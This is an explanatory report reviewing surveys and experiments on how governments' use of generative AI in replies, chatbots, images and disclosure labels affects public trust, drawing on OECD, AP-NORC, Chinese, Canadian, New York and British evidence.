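# How official government use of generative AI affects trust in public institutions

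## What official use of generative AI covers, and how trust is measured

Generative AI is software trained on very large collections of existing material to produce new text, pictures, sound or video on request. A user can create a realistic picture of a scene that never took place, or use the same tools to edit a real photograph.

Ministries, agencies, city halls and leaders' press teams now use generative AI to write announcements, answer residents and make pictures for social media. Official use means using it in any publication or reply by a public body, or by an office-holder acting in that role, on any channel. This includes what a president posts as president on a personal account, but not a party's campaign advertisements.

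Official use of generative AI could raise or lower trust. A clear, quick reply from a benefits office may improve someone's opinion of the office, while a doctored photograph may make people doubt the next genuine one. Governments that people trust can pass reforms more easily and rely less on enforcement, according to *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The report is from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, and draws on its large regular survey. Much of the research on AI and trust, though, is about news and social media, and researchers use "trust" to mean several different things.

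### Four kinds of official use

Drafting text and replies is probably the most common official use of generative AI, and the hardest to notice. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the AI-assisted share of United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024, and it has very likely risen since. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives the example of France's Services Publics+ platform, where AI helps draft replies and public servants make the final decision.

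Illustrative images decorate or explain something without reporting an event. For example, a health agency might accompany its advice on skin cancer with a generated drawing of a man checking his back for moles, which readers would not take as a report about a particular man.

Evident fiction is a scene that most viewers would recognise as invented, such as the picture of Donald Trump dressed as pope that the White House shared in May 2025.

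An altered record is a picture, recording or document of a real event that has been changed but is still presented as showing that event. In January 2026 the White House posted an arrest photograph altered to make the arrested woman appear to be crying. Altered records need their own category because people still treat pictures as evidence. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 29% of US adults were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, compared with 19% if federal agencies had verified it.

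The four kinds differ in what a viewer would come away believing, and depend little on how much of the work AI did. Changing one face in a genuine photograph takes seconds and can mislead millions of people, while a cartoon generated entirely by AI may mislead nobody. The boundaries are sometimes unclear. For example, a photorealistic "illustration" of a grateful family in a welfare leaflet can suggest that the family exists. Even if most viewers recognise a scene as fiction, some will not, and on an account with tens of millions of followers that can be many people.

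### The message, the sender and the institution

Message credibility is how accurate, authentic and believable a person finds a particular message. The usual scale comes from *Measuring message credibility* (Appelman and Sundar, 2016). Respondents typically rate how well each of those three adjectives describes a message, from 1 (very poorly) to 7 (very well), and the researcher averages the three scores. Appelman and Sundar tested the scale on news, and others have since used it for government messages.

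Source trustworthiness is how honest a person judges the sender to be. Researchers measure it in much the same format, with questions about the sender such as "How well does the word 'honest' describe this agency?" *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) used an eight-item scale of this type for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and scored its trustworthiness separately from its expertise. On average, people gave the CDC 5.93 out of 7 for expertise and 5.51 for trustworthiness.

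Institutional trust is a person's general willingness to rely on a public body, regardless of any particular thing it has published. The OECD asks people "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and counts answers of 6 or more as high or moderately high trust.

These scores can move separately because people rate a post on what they have just read, but rate the national government on years of taxes, schools, elections and news, to which one odd post adds very little. A person can dismiss a clumsy AI-made leaflet and still rely on the health service that sent it, and people who dislike a government may still believe its flood warning. The American figures fit this, since only 11% of adults trust information from federal agencies a great deal or quite a bit, yet 62% told AP-NORC that they had at some point looked something up on a federal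 website.

The order of the questions also matters. Long and colleagues had people rate each health post right after reading it, and told one group only at the end that AI had made the posts. That group had already rated the posts, so any annoyance could show only in their later answers about the CDC.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure trust or credibility. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (2023), a review of 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018, found that most distinguished between the credibility of the source, the medium and the message, but that the field had no consensus on definitions or measures. Research on AI has the same problem. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that the word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth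 of the papers were specifically about trust. The word could mean confidence that a system works or confidence in the institution running it.

*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of AI disclosure in journalism, includes an experiment with labels on images in a simulated recommendation feed. The experimenters found that the labels had no effect on trust, but they reported nothing on credibility, so readers may still have believed the labelled pictures less.

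### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary survey can show that two opinions go together but not which one caused the other. The OECD found, for instance, that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. Good experiences with official AI may build trust, but it seems at least as likely that trust in the government makes people more optimistic about its AI.

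A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what each person sees. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told one randomly chosen group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, party, schooling and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the label is the cause. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not reduce that effect. Persuasion is a separate outcome from trust, since people can change their view of a policy without thinking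 any better of the author.

Long and colleagues applied the method to a government sender. In December 2024 they recruited 1,500 US adults and showed each of them four posts from the CDC's Instagram account, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. Some people saw the posts with no mention of AI, and some with a statement that no AI was involved. Others saw a notice that AI had edited or generated the message, or learned about AI only afterwards. As far as the researchers knew, AI had made none of the posts. They used the same posts in every group so that differences in post quality could not explain differences in the scores. However, the experiment does not show how people react to the look and wording of real AI output.

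The method has other limits, and they apply to most of the experimental evidence on official AI use.

- People meet the treatment once, in a single sitting. A resident who follows a ministry online might see an AI label every day for a year. Repetition could wear away trust, or it could teach people to ignore the label, and one sitting cannot distinguish the two.

- They answer at once. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects and call for studies over longer periods. An irritation that is gone by Thursday looks the same in the data as one that lasts.

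- They are paid volunteers. Long's participants came from Prolific, a website where people take studies for money, and earned $2 each. They probably read the posts more closely than someone scrolling on a bus would. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but it does not make the participants behave like the public outside the study.

The CDC posts averaged 6.12 out of 7 for credibility, which leaves little room for the score to rise, so an experiment like this will detect damage far more easily than benefit. Trust in institutions can take decades to form, and ten minutes of reading is unlikely to shift it. Finding no change in that trust is therefore weak evidence that a steady stream of AI content would do no harm.

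Experiments on governments are also scarce. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies up to early 2025, of which 12.4% used survey experiments and only 21 concerned public administration.

### Party and the trend in trust

Repeated polls track trust among real publics over several years, which the experiments do not. But a fall in trust alongside growth in official AI use does not show that one caused the other, as the American figures for 2026 illustrate.

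AP-NORC, with funding from the non-profit organisation USAFacts, surveyed 1,036 US adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection, which is a better basis for national estimates than volunteers from a website, though the response rate was only 10.3%. The margin of error was plus or minus 4.1 percentage points. For the agencies, AP-NORC asked how much people trust "information from them about the government", which falls somewhere between source trustworthiness and institutional trust. The table gives the percentage who trusted that information at least a moderate amount.

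| AP-NORC poll | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Republicans | 48 | 26 | 49 |
| Independents | 35 | 37 | 41 |
| Democrats | 56 | 72 | 41 |

The top row shows overall trust falling from 48% to 44% as generative AI spread through government. That drop is small enough to be sampling error, though strong trust fell more clearly. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem* (2026) reports that the share trusting agencies' information a great deal or quite a bit went from 18% to 11%, the largest fall among 15 sources. The party rows make it hard to blame AI for the decline. Between 2024 and 2026, trust rose by 23 points among Republicans and fell by 31 among Democrats, though both groups were judging the same agencies. If AI content lowered trust across the board, it is hard to see why Republican trust nearly doubled. The party in the White House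 did change over that period, from Joe Biden's Democrats to Trump's Republicans.

Control of the White House is not the whole explanation either, because Trump was also president in 2020, when Democrats trusted agencies' information slightly more than Republicans did. The Associated Press report on the poll, which Fortune published as *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026), lists other upheavals of his second term: the closure of agencies, the loss of thousands of federal staff, changed vaccine advice, and the Environmental Protection Agency's withdrawal of a scientific finding that had underpinned climate policy. Any of these could affect trust more than a generated picture could.

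Official AI images may still have contributed a little to the swing in both directions by annoying Democrats and amusing Republicans. But the AI questions that AP-NORC reported concern chatbots, search results and the technology's future effects, not whether people had seen AI content from the government. An effect of two or three points would also fall within the margin of error, which is wider still for each party alone. Detecting it would require an experiment comparing people who saw such content with similar people who did not.

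Outside the United States, average trust has been much steadier. The OECD surveyed 33 of its member countries, mostly between September and November 2025 and mostly through online samples matched to each population. An average of 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low or no trust. In the 29 countries with data for both years, the share with high or moderately high trust was 40.0% in 2023 and 40.7% in 2025. Large changes in single countries cancel out in the average, so its steadiness does not prove that AI is harmless. The American swing likewise does not prove that AI damaged trust.

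Trust varies by party in these countries too. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 54% of people who had voted for a governing party trusted the national government, against 28% of those who had not. The gap was 39 points in Italy and 7 in Lithuania. There is a gap even in trust in the civil service, which is supposed to be politically neutral. It widened on average from 10 points in 2021 to 15 in 2025, because trust fell among people who had not voted for the government. Any study of official AI use that does not record how its participants vote therefore misses one of the strongest influences on their answers.

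The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American non-profit, asked Americans the identical question in spring 2026. In its report, *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*, 27% said they trusted the federal government. A few months later, AP-NORC found a figure of 44%. Much of the gap comes from the questions, because the Partnership asked about the government as a whole, while AP-NORC asked about information from federal agencies and counted "a moderate amount" as trust.

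## AI-drafted replies and government chatbots

Better-written replies are probably the most direct way for generative AI to raise trust in a public body. People also react to learning that AI wrote a reply, so it helps to start with experiments in which they judge only the text.

### Rewritten replies in China

Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, took 20 real exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where people write to local officials and get formal written answers. They chose four for each of five situations: service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote both sides of each exchange. It edited the officials' replies to make them more polite, empathetic and clear while keeping a professional tone. In the citizens' messages, it softened accusations,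 reworded confusing passages and cut repetition.

Each of 220 citizens read six messages from members of the public and rated the official reply to each. Three replies were in the officials' own words and three were AI rewrites, with the situations that got rewrites chosen at random. Because everyone rated both kinds, differences in how generously people score could not bias the comparison. Separately, 214 civil servants each rated six messages from citizens, half original and half rewritten. Zhang and Nie did not tell either group that AI had changed any of the text.

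The citizens rated the rewritten replies higher on all six scales, which ran from 1 to 5. After adjusting for age, education and similar traits, politeness rose by 0.34 points, satisfaction with the content by 0.28, the reply's contribution to trust in government by 0.27, emotional satisfaction with its empathy also by 0.27, and the feeling of being heard by 0.24. Clarity rose by only 0.10, with a margin of error extending to zero. Most of the benefit seems to have come from tone. This is encouraging for an office whose letters are accurate but cold, but it also means that a warm reply might win trust without being any more useful.

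The trust result is statistically fairly solid, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.38. It measures something narrower than institutional trust, because the question was how much this particular reply added to the person's trust in government. Zhang and Nie chose that question because they think trust builds gradually through many such encounters, though a single survey cannot show this happening.

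There are other reasons for caution.

- The rewriting instructions included reassuring people, where appropriate, by outlining the steps under way. A model following them could promise more than the official had, and the raters would have had no means of noticing.

- The participants were judging replies to strangers. A person whose own drain is blocked may care less about courtesy and more about when someone is coming.

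- Of the citizens, 73% were 35 or younger, 88% had at least an undergraduate degree and 92% lived in cities.

- Some of the significance tests look too good. Zhang and Nie report that clarity rose from 3.89 to 3.91 for service requests and that this tiny difference was highly significant, which is hard to believe with a few hundred ratings. The adjusted estimates above are the safer guide.

Civil servants rated the rewritten messages from citizens 0.52 points higher for politeness, 0.39 higher for respectfulness, and somewhat higher for clarity and ease of reply. Zhang and Nie also expected the rewriting to do some harm, because officials use anger and distress to judge which cases need attention first, and a politer complaint might look less urgent. They therefore asked how urgent each message seemed and how much empathy a reply would need.

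Officials rated rewritten messages 0.07 points lower on urgency and 0.11 lower on needed empathy, differences small enough to be chance. The empathy average combines shifts in opposite directions. Officials thought rewritten complaints (3.24 against 3.50) and requests needed less empathy, but rewritten emergencies and suggestions needed slightly more. Zhang and Nie suggest that the model stripped emotional language out of complaints but may have added expressions of concern elsewhere. In emergencies, the facts also convey urgency whatever the wording. With only 214 officials, the study could easily miss a real drop of a tenth of a point, so the result does not rule out the feared harm. Citizens' own ratings of empathy in the replies, a separate measure, did rise.

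### Letters from legislators

The best-known US experiment of this type concerns replies to letters sent to members of Congress. Each House member represents about 747,000 people and receives far more mail than a small staff can answer individually. Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University published the experiment in 2023, using GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes the design. Participants judged several replies to a constituent's letter: one that a person wrote with AI support, one that AI generated under strong human oversight, and one that AI produced alone. They also saw either an ordinary human-written reply or a generic form letter. For each reply, they rated the statement "the legislator can be trusted", a measure of source trustworthiness. Some groups learned which replies AI had drafted and others did not.

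In an experiment by Kreps and Jakesch, replies involving AI earned more trust than a form letter, especially when a person was also involved. They ran a second experiment comparing relevant AI replies with irrelevant ones, because models at that time often produced off-topic text. They warned against overstating their results.

A form letter is easy to improve on, but it is a realistic comparison because an overloaded office is often choosing between a generic reply and no reply. Comparing AI drafts with thoughtful personal letters would make current practice look better than it is. The experiment is better evidence that people dislike boilerplate than that they like AI. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the quality gain is probably larger today. However, the public is also more familiar with AI text, which could reduce the gain because more people may now suspect that a machine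 wrote any smooth letter.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned US survey experiment on a related question: whether people feel less valued by their representatives once they know that AI may be writing the replies. This is a better question than whether one letter reads well, because if every office sends warm, personal-sounding letters, a warm reply no longer shows that anyone read the constituent's message.

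Earlier research at Purdue University similarly found that people who expected lawmakers to pay less attention to email once AI-written messages became common still supported using generative AI in political communication. One explanation the researchers gave is that people expect the technology to improve or see no good alternative.

*The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025), presented to a congressional committee, describes a more recent survey of 1,001 US adults, conducted between August and October 2025. More than 40% of those who had not contacted their representatives believed that members did not care about their concerns. Respondents rated town halls highest among ways to communicate with members. Only 21% thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be effective, and it was the only option that most respondents said they would be unlikely to use.

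Neblo's respondents rated the idea of a machine answering for their representative, while participants in the other two experiments rated finished text. People can dislike that idea and still prefer a machine's letter to a form letter. Neblo also asked about political contact, where much of the purpose is to be heard by a person. Someone who only wants to know which form to fill in may not mind whether a person or a machine answers.

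### Does trust in government carry over to a chatbot?

An official can check an AI-drafted letter before it goes out, but a chatbot usually answers the public with no one checking, and people have to decide whether to rely on it. Researchers use the term "trust transfer" for when people extend their trust in a familiar body to an unfamiliar service. If this happens with chatbots, a government with a good reputation could introduce one fairly easily.

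*Trusting Humans or Bots* (2025) reports an experiment with 318 Chinese adults. Each read a randomly assigned news report that either praised or criticised government services. They then imagined using an official website to ask about an agency's office hours, where they were randomly assigned either a member of staff or a government chatbot. They then rated, on five-point scales, their trust in the government, the risk they saw, their trust in the online service and their intention to use it.

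People who got the chatbot saw more risk and were less inclined to use the service than people who got a member of staff, but their trust in the service was not measurably different. The researchers suggest that the reluctance came from discomfort with a machine and had little to do with doubts about its competence, which is consistent with how easy the question was.

People who trusted the government more also trusted the service more, and on average this link was stronger when a human answered than when a chatbot did. The pattern varied with perceived risk. When people saw little risk, those with high trust in the government trusted the chatbot more than the human, while those with low trust preferred the human. When they saw high risk, it made no difference whether a chatbot or a human answered. On this evidence, a chatbot helps a trusted government with low-stakes questions but does little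 to win over people who distrust it.

The transfer finding is mostly a correlation, because the study randomly assigned people to the chatbot condition but did not randomly vary their trust in the government. One of the two questions on risk asked whether government services are "safe and reliable", which is close to asking about trust. The researchers also dropped people who misremembered whether a human or a chatbot had served them, which can make the remaining groups less alike. About 90% of the sample had a university degree, and no participant interacted with an actual chatbot.

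Trust probably depends a good deal on the stakes. Aoki (2020) found that people trusted chatbots' answers about tax and childcare support much less than answers about sorting rubbish. Questions about office hours are closer in stakes to questions about sorting rubbish.

### Canada's trials with real users

Canada has tried a chatbot, AI Answers, on people with real questions. It gives short answers in plain language, draws only on federal government websites and links to a page where the user can check the answer. Under each answer is the warning "AI can make mistakes, always check your answer." The Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reported on the first trial, which ran for 19 days in June and July 2025, and the Canada.ca Experience Office has since published results from two more.

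| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers judged accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

Government experts checked a share of the answers in each trial, including 800 in the first, and accuracy was almost the same in English and French. In the second trial, the proportion of answers that were fully correct and useful rose from 66% to 80.5%. In the first trial, 22% of users who left feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit an office, and 52% said they had saved time searching and reading. Reviewers found no harmful answers and no successful attempts to manipulate the system.

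Accuracy rose while satisfaction fell. The Experience Office points to the more complex topics in the last trial, including employment insurance, public service pensions and Indian Status. That may well be right, since a correct answer to a complicated insurance claim may still not solve the person's problem, and people rarely give bad news a good rating even when it is correct. The invitations also appeared on different pages each time, so the three groups of users were not comparable. Whatever the cause, an agency that tracks only accuracy would miss what users think of the service.

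The trials did not measure trust, and the feedback came from people who had chosen to try a chatbot and then to comment. Few visitors tried one. A banner at the bottom of the Contact page drew clicks on 2% of visits, compared with an average of 0.5% on the employment insurance pages and about 0.03% on the health pages. Banners rarely get much higher click rates, so this does not prove that Canadians were avoiding AI, but the users were probably more favorable to AI than the average visitor.

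If the checked answers were typical, an accuracy of 96.7% also means that about 100 of the 3,222 questions in the last trial got wrong answers. The harm depends on the subject and on whether people follow the link. A wrong answer about where to find a form wastes a few minutes, while one about a benefit deadline could cause someone to lose the benefit.

### New York's chatbot and its wrong advice

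New York City's chatbot for businesses is an example of a government chatbot that made serious errors. The city launched the chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI technology, in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. According to THE CITY (2024), a local news outlet, the launch announcement promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. Wilkins, in *Fight City Hall*, quotes one answer saying that employers could take a portion of their workers' tips and another saying that a shop could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law bans cashless stores. The tips answer followed relevant information about the rules, from which the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion. Restricting a chatbot to official sources,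 as Canada also does, therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business* recounts other errors about the minimum wage and landlords' duties towards tenants with federal housing subsidies.

The city kept the chatbot online. According to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it was "wrong in some areas" but defended the decision and promised improvements. Staff strengthened the warning on the page, which now told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) found that the city had also improved some answers and seemed to have narrowed the questions the tool would accept. The warnings fit poorly with the original promise, because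 a shopkeeper who consults a city service about city law wants answers to rely on and would still be liable after following bad advice.

The chatbot lasted almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would end it, and the city had taken it down by February 4. Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot that was caught telling businesses* (2026) quotes him as saying it cost about half a million dollars. He was looking for savings to close a budget gap, and the chatbot, a predecessor's failed project, was easy to cut.

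No one polled New Yorkers before and after the reports, so the effect on trust in the city is unknown. It might have been small, because few residents run a business and ask a chatbot about it. But *Trusting Humans or Bots* cites research finding that people tend to hold the government responsible when an official AI system fails, and that they generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one human's mistake to other humans. If both findings hold in practice, New York's errors could reduce trust in the city and also in a later, better chatbot.

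### When AI handles the decision

Some public bodies use AI to process cases and inform decisions, as well as to give information through chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment on how people in the United Kingdom react to AI in decisions about tax, welfare and bail. The experiment involved no AI-written letters, pictures or chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about generated content. It is useful here because it measured trust and people's sense of control separately, and the two moved in different directions.

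Wuttke and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They analysed answers from 1,198 people recruited through Prolific. Everyone read three short scenarios, one each on tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and for each scenario chance assigned one of five versions. One described human officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it faster, more consistently or at lower cost. The remaining three repeated those benefits and added one risk:

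- dependency, where the state has lost the staff and skills to manage without the AI;

- contestability, where people cannot effectively challenge its decisions;

- assessability, where nobody can see how it reaches them.

After each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "In this country, you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions." Other statements were about whether people were losing control over important government decisions.

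| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When participants read only about the benefits, trust rose by half a point, but they felt less in control than those who had read about human officials. Adding any of the three risks lowered trust to about half a point below the human version and raised the feeling of lost control by more than a full point. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success," in which visible efficiency gains encourage wider use and wider use makes the loss of control more noticeable.

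Some of these differences arise because the scenarios were not evenly matched. The human version of the tax scenario mentioned tedious work, mistakes and slow refunds, while the AI version mentioned only advantages. The gain in trust may largely be a reaction to quick refunds, whether people or AI process them. The risk versions were also strongly worded, with the contestability version describing tax administration as a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" after mass staff cuts. A human bureaucracy that sacked its experts and ignored appeals would presumably lose trust too, but no version tested that. The experiment shows that people object to unaccountable administration, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI adds to the objection.

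The results also varied more by subject than the overall averages suggest. For welfare, trust fell clearly only in the version about opaque decisions. The drops for dependency and contestability were about 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. Trust in the human version started lower for welfare than for tax or bail, which left slightly less room to fall. The welfare scenario also described delays that cause hardship, and people may accept more risk from a system that pays urgent claims in a day.

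It is also unclear which government people were rating. Each scenario first asked them to imagine that their own country worked in a certain way, and the trust questions then referred to "this country". Some people will have answered about the imagined state, which would explain how reading a few paragraphs moved a measure of general trust by half a point, when such trust normally changes slowly.

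Chatbots can raise the same worry about control if they replace staff. Canada's service links to official pages, and phone lines and offices remain open, so people can ask staff about a strange answer. If an agency closed its phone line because its chatbot was doing well, someone given a wrong answer would be much closer to the contestability scenario.

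## What happens when official content is labelled as AI-made

The citizens in Zhang and Nie's experiment preferred the rewritten replies without knowing that AI had rewritten them. A public body that discloses its AI use may lose some of that gain. It would usually do so with a disclosure label, a visible notice that AI made or altered the content. Most are process labels, which state only how the content was made ("AI-generated"). A harm label also warns that the content may mislead.

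In most experiments on process labels, people rate the same content lower when it carries one. This drop, called the label penalty, comes from what people think when they learn that AI was involved. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, describe mostly negative effects on credibility and trustworthiness in earlier research. They were writing about news, where most of the evidence comes from, but Long and colleagues also found lower credibility for labelled messages from the CDC.

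### A labelled article about a public policy

The most representative sample comes from Britain. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults in mid-2024 from a panel that a survey company recruits by choosing home addresses at random. Everyone read a short article, on a page that looked like BBC News, about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment people get whether or not they work, and a trial of it in Wales. For half of the readers, the page ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon.

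The table shows how much the label changed the average answer. The plausible range is the 95% confidence interval, worked out from the published standard errors.

| Question | Scale | Change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the article's accuracy | 1 to 5 | −0.16 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Interest in learning more about UBI | 1 to 4 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| Support for UBI | 1 to 5 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
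| Concern about misinformation in online news | 1 to 5 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |

The label clearly lowered confidence in the article and interest in the policy, by about 4% and 3% of the length of each scale. The drop in confidence is small but not trivial, equivalent to one reader in six moving down one step on the scale and the rest not moving. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that argued only for UBI, which readers rated 0.10 points lower on accuracy than a balanced version. The label therefore lowered the article's ratings by at least roughly as much as open one-sidedness did.

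Support for UBI and concern about misinformation hardly changed. People's views on a welfare policy reflect political opinions formed over years, so a label at the foot of one article is unlikely to change them.

A government label might not have quite the same effect. The content Wang and colleagues tested appeared to come from a news outlet, and the label named ChatGPT, so some readers may have reacted to the brand. The study also covered only one policy and a single reading, and one label applied to both the text and the picture. Its accuracy question measured only one of the three parts of message credibility.

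Before the article, a random half of the sample read a few neutral sentences about what generative AI is and how news outlets use it. The label lowered confidence by only about 0.08 points in this group, compared with 0.24 points among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI seem more ordinary, so the label was less of a shock.

That is plausible, but the gap narrowed from both sides. The explanation raised confidence in the labelled article by about 0.11 points and lowered it in the unlabelled one by about 0.05, though the second change could easily be chance. If it is real, the gap shrank partly because readers had started to doubt the unlabelled article too. In 2024, 53% of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Far more people know about it now, so the same label might lower confidence less today.

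The penalty is similar in size for news headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. An AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points. A "false" label lowered them by 9.3 points, so people do not take "AI-generated" to mean untrue.

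The AI label made readers slightly more doubtful of headlines, by about the same amount whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. It did not help readers tell accurate information from inaccurate information. On this measure, labelling would only hurt an agency whose information is accurate, although the agency may have other reasons to label, such as a belief that citizens are entitled to know. Trust in the news and in journalists did not change.

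Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, written by one of the researchers behind an influential 2022 experiment on news, reports that an AI label lowers trust by 7 to 14 percentage points. Altay and Gilardi calculated that labels in that experiment lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Later experiments found effects similar to the lower figures, so those are the better guide to what an agency should expect.

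### Why people mark labelled content down

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. The oldest is that people think machines lack judgement. According to Darden, some people expect a machine to be more accurate because they believe it has no bias or emotion, while others think it cannot be trusted without empathy and moral sense. The second reaction, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, tends to be stronger for tasks that involve evaluation and after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes. Consistent with this, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reports that labels have little effect on people's enjoyment of light AI content such as funny videos but lower the perceived quality and credibility of news and political content.

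Wang and colleagues found that an AI label reduced confidence in a one-sided article and a balanced one by almost the same amount. They had expected the one-sided article to lose more, as it should if judgement were the only factor.

The explanation with the best experimental support is that people read "AI-generated" as "no human was involved". Altay and Gilardi tested this with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw labelled headlines with no explanation. Others first read a definition of the label, and chance decided which one:

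- AI had improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article;

- AI had written a first draft from sources that a journalist supplied;

- AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

When the label came with no definition, it lowered ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale. The drop was similar, at 0.08 points, when people read that AI had done everything. The label did not detectably lower ratings when people read that AI had polished the text or written a first draft. When asked what the label usually means, people agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article.

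Most ministries probably don't fully automate their writing. When an official chooses the subject and corrects the draft, the label "AI-generated" wrongly suggests to most readers that the work was fully automated, and the agency loses trust over something it didn't do. A label such as "Staff wrote this page and used AI to simplify the wording" might avoid that loss.

I would expect less from such a label in practice than in the experiment, however.

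Participants read their definition twice and answered a question about it, so they gave it more attention than readers usually give a line at the foot of a web page. Even so, the effects were tiny, and among Americans only the "polished" definition clearly did better than no definition.

The assumption that AI-labelled content is fully automated also helps to explain older results. In both the 2022 experiment and Toff and Simon's *Or they could just not use it?*, participants were told that the AI had worked on its own, so the measured penalties apply to that kind of use. Toff and Simon's American readers rated labelled news articles 3.6 points less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair. The penalty was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used.

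The remaining explanation is that readers may suspect the publisher's motives, taking AI as a sign that it is cutting costs and has stopped caring about quality. Li and Lu (2026) tested this with 1,171 people in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, but they used news images, so their result applies to governments only by analogy. AI-generated images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the notice with them said. But people reacted better when the notice said the image protected victims' privacy than when it said the image saved money or gave no reason.

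A health agency could often truthfully give a similar privacy reason, since a generated face spares a real patient from appearing in a leaflet about a stigmatised illness. People may react differently to the cost-saving reason when it comes from government, because readers may resent a newspaper that saves money at their expense, whereas a city that saves money is saving its residents' taxes. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, trust in government rose when people read that AI made public services faster, more consistent or cheaper. Nobody appears to have tested the two reasons on a label from a public body.

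A legal duty to label may not remove the suspicion either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media posts, summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The experiments measured trust in the discloser, which is closer to source trustworthiness than to belief in a message.

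### Labelled messages still persuade

A government that publishes an article about a new policy usually wants people to support the policy as well as believe the article. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports an American experiment with 1,601 people that compared how labelled and unlabelled messages affected support for policies. On a 100-point scale of support, the group that saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than the group that saw no label, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 2.0, and 1.0 point less than the group that thought a human expert was the author. Chance could explain either difference.

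About 95% of those who saw the label later said that AI was the author, so people had noticed it. Older participants were an exception to the overall result and moved 3.1 points less for the AI than for the human expert.

The researchers also found no drop in perceived accuracy, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Several differences in design could explain this. The label described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, so it praised the author as well as disclosing the use of AI. The participants came from Prolific, where people tend to know AI text well, as did the British readers who had just read about generative AI. The penalty among those readers was only about 2% of the scale, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Also, 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message, which weakens the contrast between the groups.

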